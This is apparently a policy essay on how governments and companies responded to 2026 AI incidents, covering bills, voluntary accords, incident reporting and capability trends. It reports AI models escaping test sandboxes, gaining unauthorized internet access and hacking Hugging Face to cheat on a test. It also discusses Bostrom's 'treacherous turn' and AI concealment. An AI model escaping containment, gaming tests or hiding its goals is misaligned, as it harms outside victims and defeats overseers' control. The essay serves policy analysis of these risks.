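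Several cases don't fit this pattern. The British institute has no statutory basis but did better than the EU's high-risk rules, which do. The International AI Safety Report has neither legal force nor a large budget but has kept to its original purpose. The British and American institutes are the most useful comparison because they began in the same month with the same job and similar legal status. They diverged because Labour wanted the institute it inherited, while the Trump administration was at best ambivalent about its own. Funding is hard to separate from this political support, since a government that values a body will usually fund it.

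The statutes have also had an easier test than Biden's order did, because none has yet faced a hostile government with the votes to repeal it. The parties that governed California and New York when the laws passed still do, and the same president leads the European Commission. SB 53 is only 14 months old, slightly younger than the order was when Trump revoked it.

Three laws observed over a few years allow only weak conclusions. Suppose each of the three laws that came from the 2023 wave had a 20 percent chance of repeal every year, more than four times the yearly rate at which American domestic programmes undergo major change or end. All three would still survive a year about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Their survival so far is therefore compatible with statutes being either very durable or rather fragile.

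The content of the measures may matter as much as their form. Both American states dropped their most demanding provisions before enacting a law. What remains mostly requires companies to disclose information, which is a small burden and gives them less reason to fight for repeal. The EU went further by giving the Commission power to take a model off the market. If the Commission uses that power against a major American company, the Act will face a much harder test than it has so far.

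## What followed the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026?

Most measures in the 2023 wave were responses to warnings about what AI might do. From late 2025, governments also had incidents to respond to, but the early ones led to few rule changes. Then, in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Over the next four and a half months, six companies signed an accord with the White House, OpenAI twice paused part of its training, and members of Congress proposed several AI safety bills, none of which has become law.

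### The incidents before July

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The company testified to a House committee the next month, but no new rules followed. In February 2026 a security firm reported that an unidentified hacker had used Claude to help steal data from Mexican government agencies, though some of the agencies denied a breach. The case drew little official response in the United States.

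In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had escaped during safety testing from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, report that Mythos gained internet access it was not supposed to have and emailed a researcher about its task. The escape did no known harm outside the company.

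Mythos did affect policy, mainly because it was so good at hacking. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), the order was meant to strengthen the country's defences as models like Mythos exposed weaknesses in them, but it did not require companies to share information about their latest models.

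Officials had therefore begun to act before July. They were responding to what an attacker could do with a model, and paid less attention to what the model had done on its own.

### From disclosure to deadlines

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack with some of their safeguards removed. The models got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find answers to the test. Hugging Face reported the intrusion before anyone knew whose models were responsible.

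| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports an attack by an unidentified AI agent |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models carried it out |
| 23 July | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 3 August | A House subcommittee and fifteen attorneys general send letters |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report |
| 10 September | News breaks of a Senate investigation |
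| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord |
| 4 October | President Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
| 3 December | The Force and the companies agree on deadlines, the first of them 31 December |
| 4 December | Three frontier AI bills are on the table |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, presented the bill as a response to the incident, which its sponsors cited as an example. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a newsletter article, notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face said anything about the incident. The proposal therefore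 existed before the policy window opened, as Kingdon would have expected.

The bill also might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion, because it began in a structured test. Companies would have to report only a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, and only if these happened outside structured testing.

Within three days of the disclosure, other companies were pressing OpenAI for more information, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report but did not give a date. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack so that others could study it, and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in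 wake of OpenAI attack*.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot", evidence that capable AI agents can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions nobody directed. It also acknowledged that an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission in late May, more than six weeks before the intrusion. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious the agents' unauthorized internet use was.

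Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report the same day. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, call that investigation incomplete and limited in scope. AI has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, so OpenAI decided which outsiders to work with and what to leave out of its public report.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, objected that OpenAI had redacted many important details. He called its handling of the test "reckless" and sent the company 16 questions to answer by 1 October. A Senate hearing and a lawsuit over the incident followed.

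Several senators were also drafting laws. In mid-September John Kennedy was about to introduce his own kill-switch bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that none of these proposals had a date for a vote. In the House, 11 AI bills had left committee but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. One would require developers of advanced AI to be more transparent, report incidents and submit to outside audits.

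The House did pass a bill on data centres on 16 September. It would make state regulators consider charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need, according to an Associated Press story carried by Broadband Breakfast. Electricity bills affect voters directly, and the legislation did not require legislators to decide how companies should test their models.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

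On 29 September the White House chose an agreement with the industry over regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the president's term for AI, which he adopted officially in an executive order the same day, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

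The four-point accord centres on independent audits and companies' internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball treats it as a continuation of self-regulation.

Five days later the president announced the Super Intelligence Force to carry out the accord. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, and that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up its own organisation to write safety and security standards.

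The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the Force and the companies agreed on them for four of its goals. By 31 December each company must have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews.

Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), and Semafor calls the accord "nonbinding" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The dates still make it easier to hold companies to their promises, because anyone can check in January whether all six have hired an auditor. That check won't show what the auditors may inspect or whether anyone must act on their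 findings.

AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) describes a stricter rule. It says that on 9 October the administration began requiring all AI companies to report and fix security incidents, after an Anthropic model accessed government networks without authorization. AiSeek compiles stories from other outlets, and its article says the administration had not specified any penalties. The article is reasonable evidence that officials announced a requirement, but weak evidence that a court would enforce it.

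### Does a company need approval to release a model?

Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The public record supports only the weaker claim that the government reviews some models before release under voluntary arrangements.

Those arrangements come from the White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3, which deals with government access to frontier models before release, gave officials 60 days to act, and they finished a framework for testing models by the 1 August deadline. The administration had ordered this work seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, so the July incident did not prompt the framework, though it may have affected what officials put in it.

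*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what was in its AI framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss how the government would review frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

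No federal statute requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, nor does the June order or the accord. A company could therefore release a model over the government's objections without breaking any known federal licensing rule. It might still hold back, because the government is also a customer and could ask Congress for stricter powers. This informal pressure can work quickly, but outsiders can't tell what standard a model has to meet, and a later administration could drop the reviews without a vote.

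### The three bills and the law as it stands

Members of Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI by 4 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
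| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block a model, but sets no binding safety standards | Developer needs approval first | Model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| Republican sponsor | None | None | One (Maloy) |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which is when the July incident happened. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people or companies, so a victim like Hugging Face would have a clearer claim. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a minimum of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated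 AI research. Most of the measures would take effect only 18 months after the act passed.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, a large change from 2025, when the House voted to block such laws. On 16 September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than 15 other organisations asked the Senate to leave stronger state laws in place. They also wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits, arguing that companies' voluntary commitments would go only as far as the companies allowed.

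In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could close the policy window by forestalling stronger rules later. This is the danger in Wlezien's thermostat model, where a modest law can satisfy the demand for a strong one. Hashim wants strict regulation, but his concern would apply to any weak bill that Congress passed while attention was high.

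Congress has passed none of these bills. By 4 December, 136 days had gone by since OpenAI's disclosure, whereas the 1962 drug law was enacted 87 days after the thalidomide story. Unpassed bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next one.

The American laws written specifically for frontier AI are still the state laws that AEI reviewed, from California, New York and Illinois, and those of California and New York predate the July incident. The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, but legislators had set that date two years earlier.

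### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI changed its own practices faster than any government changed the law. It withdrew the model mainly responsible for the intrusion and tightened controls on its research systems, although this slowed research. OpenAI (2026) had announced such controls with its first disclosure. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions, on the latest models it planned to release. It also moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the full report came out on 26 August.

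OpenAI also began to require automated monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a sufficiently capable model that can use tools. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

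Another research model nevertheless gained limited internet access in September. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its paper *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

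These pauses delayed OpenAI's work in a competitive industry, so they are better evidence of real concern than a public statement. But the new incident came only weeks after the first round of changes, which suggests those changes were not enough. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. A company under more financial pressure, or one that had not recently embarrassed itself, might decide differently.

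### Why the July incident drew a larger response

Birkland's work on focusing events suggests looking for visible harm and someone to hold responsible. The four incidents differ on both.

| Incident | Did the developer disclose it? | Did a human direct the attack? | Was there an outside victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly unnamed |
| Mexican agencies | No, a security firm did | Yes | Yes |
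| Mythos escape | Yes | No | No |
| Hugging Face | Yes | No | Yes |

The developer's admission alone can't explain the difference, because Anthropic had also disclosed the spying campaign and the Mythos escape. Naming the victim wasn't enough either, since the Mexican agencies had been named, although American politicians had less reason to take up a foreign case. The July incident was the only one of the four in which AI models harmed an outsider without a human attacker to blame. Officials could treat the earlier breaches as crimes by hackers who happened to use AI. In July, the company that had built the models was also running them, and it had said so.

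The admission probably also mattered because, without it, people could have argued for months about whose models were responsible or whether a human had been in control. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's disclosure was a publicity announcement first and an apology second. Even if he was right, the disclosure gave legislators facts that the company could not later deny.

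It was also an easy story to tell, because models had broken out of a test and attacked another company in order to cheat, a motive that is easy to understand. But the Mythos escape, in which a model got out and emailed a researcher, was a good story too, and it led to much less. A simple story may help an incident spread without being enough to produce a political response.

The accumulation of incidents explains the later responses better than the early ones. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, published the week after the disclosure, called the attack the first publicly known case of its kind but argued that few people seemed ready to accept what it implied. More incidents followed. CBS News described a hacking incident disclosed by Anthropic as the fourth of its kind. According to a headline alongside Robles' article, OpenAI's agents had accessed data at two federal agencies and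 tried to hack the Education Department's website by late September. ARI and its allies wrote to the Senate about a summer "wave" of incidents, not just the one involving Hugging Face. As in Jones and Baumgartner's friction model, each new incident added to a backlog that officials had not yet dealt with.

Four cases are too few to show which feature mattered most, especially since several features changed together. The models were also more capable by July than in the previous November, so the same kind of incident might have seemed more alarming even without the other changes.

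### Other causes of the response

Several other things were pushing politicians to act at the same time. The order of events and the reasons people gave help to separate them.

The July incident's own effect is clearest in the first weeks, because the letters of 3 August, OpenAI's first training pause and the demands from other companies all came before the September warnings that Hawley later cited. The Kill Switch Act is weaker evidence than its timing suggests. Its sponsors had drafted it before the incident, which probably explains only the date of the announcement and some of the publicity.

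By September, the incidents were no longer the only cause of concern. Hawley's letter to OpenAI cited the company's report on the breach and a warning that week from three Anthropic researchers, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Solender and Curi attribute the growing concern in Congress to public warnings by several researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. ARI's letter cited both the incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as reasons to act, and accused companies of not being fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

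These warnings were also partly a result of the July breach. OpenAI's leaders had more reason to call for caution after their own models attacked another company, and Solender and Curi write that the breach led OpenAI to rally the industry to warn about AI-powered cyberattacks. A legislator who acted because of an executive's warning may therefore have been responding indirectly to the breach. Experts had given similar warnings since 2023, and Congress had passed no law to regulate frontier AI, so the executives' warnings might also have had less effect without the breach.

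The midterm elections on 3 November gave politicians another reason to be seen acting, particularly as AI was rising on voters' lists of priorities. The White House signed its accord five weeks before the vote. Activity should have dropped after the election if it had been the main cause, but the Force set its first deadlines a month later, and the two strongest bills appeared that same week.

However, the election result may have encouraged those bills. Democrats will control Congress from January, and the main sponsors of all three proposals include Democrats who will then have more say over what reaches a vote. Publishing a bill in December lets them gather support and hear objections before reintroducing it.

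## Can AI rules driven by attention arrive in time and last?

Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the three frontier AI bills in Congress, would take effect 18 months after it passed. By then, developers would probably be several generations past the models its sponsors had in mind.

### How far could AI advance in 18 months?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress with a "time horizon". Its staff estimate how long a skilled person needs for each of many tasks, mostly in software, and work out the length of task that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The growth during any delay is then

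growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If the trend held, time horizons would double five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, so that growth would raise the longest to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. If Congress also took two years to pass the bill, horizons would grow about a hundredfold before the 18 months began.

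| Delay | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months from passage to effect | 32-fold | 6-fold |
| 24 months of lawmaking | about 100-fold | 11-fold |
| Both (42 months) | about 3,250-fold | 64-fold |

METR earlier estimated a doubling time of seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that the faster pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR had seen no slowdown by November. Even so, the largest figure in the table is not a prediction. It corresponds to tasks that would take one person about 44 years, and nobody has a set of such tasks to test models on.

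A time horizon 32 times as long doesn't make a model 32 times as capable, let alone 32 times as dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

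The length of the horizon is also less certain than its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. A 10 percent change in either direction would put the 18-month rise between 23-fold and 47-fold. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

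Critics also doubt that METR's tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolation has the best models in September 2026 completing tasks of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes. Naam discusses the objection that some of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But METR's own tests also support the critics. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

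Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics. Hacking is also easy to check, because an attacker can tell whether the break-in worked, so the trend is more relevant to cyberattacks than to dangers that depend on judgement, such as running a long political deception.

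So the calculation is of little use for predicting how dangerous models will be in 2028, but it suggests that a rule written around the tests and abilities of 2027 could be out of date by the time it takes effect. Automated AI research could make rules outdated even sooner. Hashim reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI might fully take over its own development in 2027. If that happens, most of a law passed early that year would take effect after the change that its limits on automated research are meant to control.

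### Would a warning shot come early enough?

A surge of public attention can speed up a vote but does much less to shorten the 18 months that follow. Whether rules arrive in time therefore depends heavily on how early warning shots come. These are AI incidents serious enough to raise concern about much worse ones but limited enough to leave time to respond.

Optimists expect AI systems to fail in public many times before any of them can do irreparable harm. Models are far better at some things than others, so one might attempt something harmful and fail. A series of smaller failures, such as AI agents stealing money or threatening their users, could persuade most people of the risk without any single disaster. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) quotes Simon MacDougall, a privacy strategist, who told a conference in June that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation". He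 thought timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine all matter. The July break-in at Hugging Face fits this view, since it did limited damage but still led to a Senate investigation and several bills.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on AI risk, expected much less warning. They thought AI could go from apparently safe to beyond control quite quickly, with perhaps only a narrow range of ability between a system too weak to frighten anyone and one too strong to stop. The best reply is that uneven abilities widen this range, because a model can be an expert hacker and still misjudge whether it will get caught. July's events partly support this reply, since they show that a model can do something alarming without doing anything catastrophic, but they don't show how many more such incidents will come before an irreversible one.

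A capable system might also hide its intentions. In what Bostrom called the "treacherous turn", an AI behaves well while it is weak because misbehaving would get it corrected, then acts on its real goals once nobody can stop it. Developers could make this more likely by training away the misbehaviour they can see, which would leave only misbehaviour that the AI delays until it can succeed. But developers retrain and replace models often, so a model that expects to lose its current goals in the next round of training has a reason to act early, even if it will probably fail. Incident records can't show whether AIs are more likely to wait or act early, because they don't include successful concealment.

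Companies can also conceal problems, since they have the best evidence of dangerous behaviour and the most to lose from publishing it. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from a report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A company that wants a reputation for caution has some reason to disclose problems, as Anthropic did with the Mythos escape, but a warning system that relies on this motive will get the least information from the companies that care least about such a reputation.

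Repeated minor incidents could also come to seem normal, as unusual weather did for the Twitter users in Moore and colleagues' study. By the time a serious incident occurs, hospitals and banks may depend on the model that caused it, and officials may accept a quick repair because switching it off would be too disruptive. In 2026, each new incident seemed instead to add to the pressure on politicians, but those events cover only a few months, while the Twitter users took years to lose interest. Publishing test results together might help delay that loss of interest, since one report every six months would probably be harder to ignore than weekly scores.

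Finally, a shock may produce the wrong response. Within a year of the Soviet Union launching the satellite Sputnik in 1957, Congress had passed a law to fund science education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. An alarming Chinese AI model could likewise lead American politicians to speed up AI development by removing restrictions on American companies.

Attention could also go to a different AI problem. At the conference that Bracy describes, Gill Whitehead of Oxford University said that society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children" and that more incidents would lead to more regulation. A law on chatbots for teenagers could do a lot of good without affecting how companies test their most capable models. The usual advice is to have proposals ready, because politicians in a hurry tend to use what is available. This improves the odds of a relevant law,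 but people who want a faster AI race can prepare proposals too.

### Money, state laws and the veto

An AI law passed during a period of alarm will face opponents who stay interested after the public loses interest. Leading the Future, a political group funded largely by AI investors and executives, announced more than $100 million in funding in 2025. It chose Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target. Supporters of regulation also have funding, including $20 million that Anthropic gave to one group. Hashim and colleagues report that AI spending in the 2028 election is likely to be far higher than in the midterms. Any federal law passed in 2027 would therefore become a campaign issue almost immediately, possibly before most of it had taken effect.

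The president may veto a law. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that strict AI rules would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. He sees this as a chance for Congress to write modest rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. If the president blocked every strict bill until his term ends in January 2029, Congress would lose the same two years calculated above.

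The veto could make a law more durable, though. A bill the president signs would have some Republican support, and Congress is less likely to repeal laws that both parties voted for. But to get his signature, the sponsors might have to drop the provisions that matter most.

Disputes over state laws also affect whether AI rules last. In June 2026, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft that would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not joined it. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, calls the act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

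Companies reasonably prefer one set of rules to many, and a small developer may struggle to follow several states' laws at once. But California and New York can keep enforcing their own laws whoever is president, as long as federal law allows it. If Congress overrides state laws and a later administration stops enforcing the federal law, no rules would be enforced.

A draft bill Anthropic has been showing to legislators illustrates how a weak law could hinder a stronger one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

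According to Hashim, the Commerce Department would then have to ask a federal court to block the model. The court would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators', and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer and users. The bill would also override the state laws on frontier AI, and the department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model, so only another act of Congress could strengthen the rules.

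Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". There is a case for involving a court, because an administration that could block any model on its own authority might use that power against companies it disliked. After criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and would change. The inability to tighten standards is a more serious obstacle to making the rules last. The ozone treaty also began with weak limits, but its members could strengthen them without starting again.

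### How should AI companies report incidents?

A standing system for collecting reports would keep working between surges of attention. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, rail and healthcare, and identified seven choices that a designer has to make. They found that one system rarely serves both to punish wrongdoing and to learn from mistakes, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer a report. Their findings suggest two separate systems for AI:

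| Choice | System for accountability | System for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hold companies responsible | Find hazards before they cause harm |
| Who reports, and to whom | Developers, to a regulator | Employees, users and researchers, to a body that cannot punish them |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Mainly safety, since sharing security flaws can help attackers |
| How far the danger has gone | Serious harm | Near misses and known flaws |
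| Enforcement | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Known to the regulator | Confidential or anonymous |
| What follows | Audits and penalties | Analysis and shared warnings |

Near misses matter because they far outnumber serious accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. A law that requires reports only of deaths and large losses would miss most of the available information.

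Companies will also use any gap in the definition of an incident. Some American states required firms to report data breaches but exempted encrypted data, and firms did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap because it exempts structured testing.

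Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's voluntary reporting system, which many people want AI to copy, would transfer. American railways tried a version, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers compete fiercely, guard technical details and have almost no unions to help run a scheme. Mandatory reporting of serious incidents therefore looks like the safer starting point, with a quick first notice and a fuller account later. California and New York have begun to build such systems, though neither provides much of a way to report near misses.

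### Why raw incident counts mislead

Once reports come in, people will want to know whether AI is getting more dangerous, and the number of reports can't tell them. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that a count combines three things:

recorded incidents = harm rate per use × amount of use × share of incidents reported

Suppose AI agents carry out 10 million tasks in one year and one task in 100,000 causes harm. That makes 100 harmful incidents, and if people report a fifth of them, an incident database records 20. The next year, agents carry out 40 million tasks, one in 200,000 causes harm, and heavy news coverage raises the share reported to half. There are now 200 harmful incidents and 100 records. Recorded incidents have risen fivefold, while actual incidents have doubled and the risk per task has halved.

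Self-driving cars are easier to judge because California requires companies testing them to report collisions and miles driven. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with 75 incidents from a public database built largely on news stories, where incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported. They concluded that statistical models could not estimate the risk from such data alone. They propose that expert panels, guided by the models, declare which phase a type of harm has reached, such as "rare" or "rapid expansion", much as health agencies do with epidemics.

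Badly supported claims can spread quickly in the meantime. Four days after the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model", a *Guardian* headline presented the post as a study. Frontier AI has no public equivalent of miles driven. The nearest measure would be how many tasks agents perform or how many hours they run. Only the companies have those figures, so a reporting law should require them too.

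### Rules that tighten when models improve

A law could also specify in advance what happens when models reach a certain ability. For example, outside testing could become compulsory once any model can break into a well-defended network without help. This kind of trigger suits AI better than one based on incidents, because it can take effect before anyone is harmed and does not depend on news coverage.

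A legal trigger based on a model's time horizon would be hard to apply because time horizons are hard to measure precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had set its trigger at 24 hours, the developer and the regulator could have disagreed about whether the model had reached it, and both could have cited this estimate. The interval was so wide because the test contained few very long tasks and was nearly too easy for the best models.

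Triggers based on specific dangerous tasks would be easier to apply, since a model either completes the task or does not. A regulator would need the power to replace tasks that become too easy, and to treat an unclear result as a completed task until the developer shows otherwise. Developers would still have a reason to keep a model's score just below the trigger. California's and New York's laws use thresholds for computing power, which is easier to measure, but these can miss a small and dangerous model.

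The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit may rest on more reliable numbers than a fixed threshold, because the doubling time held up much better than the horizons in ErnestScribbler's analysis. He warns, however, that the doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people for its harder tasks, which he could not check.

### Halt orders and evaluators inside companies

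Emergency orders are an exception to the 18-month wait. Hashim and colleagues write that the Commerce Secretary could order a model halted almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed. Such an order needs no tests or technical standards in advance, so Congress could bring this power into force long before the rest of the law. But an order would not affect copies that people have already downloaded, and it helps only if the secretary learns of the danger in time.

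The government evaluators the bill would place inside companies could provide that information. Because they would work there every day, they would also have a steady caseload, like crash investigators, and would not have to wait for a company to admit to a problem. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) wants embedded independent reviewers to start right away, before Congress settles the rest of its approach.

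The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, whose supervisors were slow to act on weaknesses they knew about, is a warning against relying too much on evaluators. Evaluators would need a duty to report their findings to someone who must respond by a deadline. It also matters who employs them. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their own evaluators, who would need no licence. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on social media that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available".

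The halt power would probably attract the most opposition if anyone used it. Israel's parliament got rid of a commissioner whose power to delay bills annoyed its members, and blocking an American company's main product would anger people with far more money. Regular exercises with the companies would keep the power usable, and clear conditions for using it would make it easier to defend.

### Writing the bills before the next incident

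Congress is better placed than it was in July because it now has three detailed bills. Baird wants it to go further and create a commission of legislators, former officials, companies and independent experts, with six months to produce a first report. Her precedent is a task force that the Markle Foundation, which she then ran, set up in April 2002. Within six months it published a plan for sharing intelligence. Agencies began to follow the plan, the official commission on the September 11 attacks took up its ideas, and Congress later made them law. Baird is describing her own organisation's success, but this sequence is at least better than that of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed before anyone had investigated the attacks.

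METR's horizon doubles 1.7 times in six months, about a threefold rise, so a six-month commission adds a fairly short delay if it keeps to its deadline. But legislators might use it as a reason to put off a vote. They could avoid this by continuing to work on the existing bills and setting a date for the commission's proposals to reach committee. Don Beyer, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, is already asking experts to comment on the text, which gives critics the same chance to find faults that Kefauver's critics had before 1962.

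### The case for waiting

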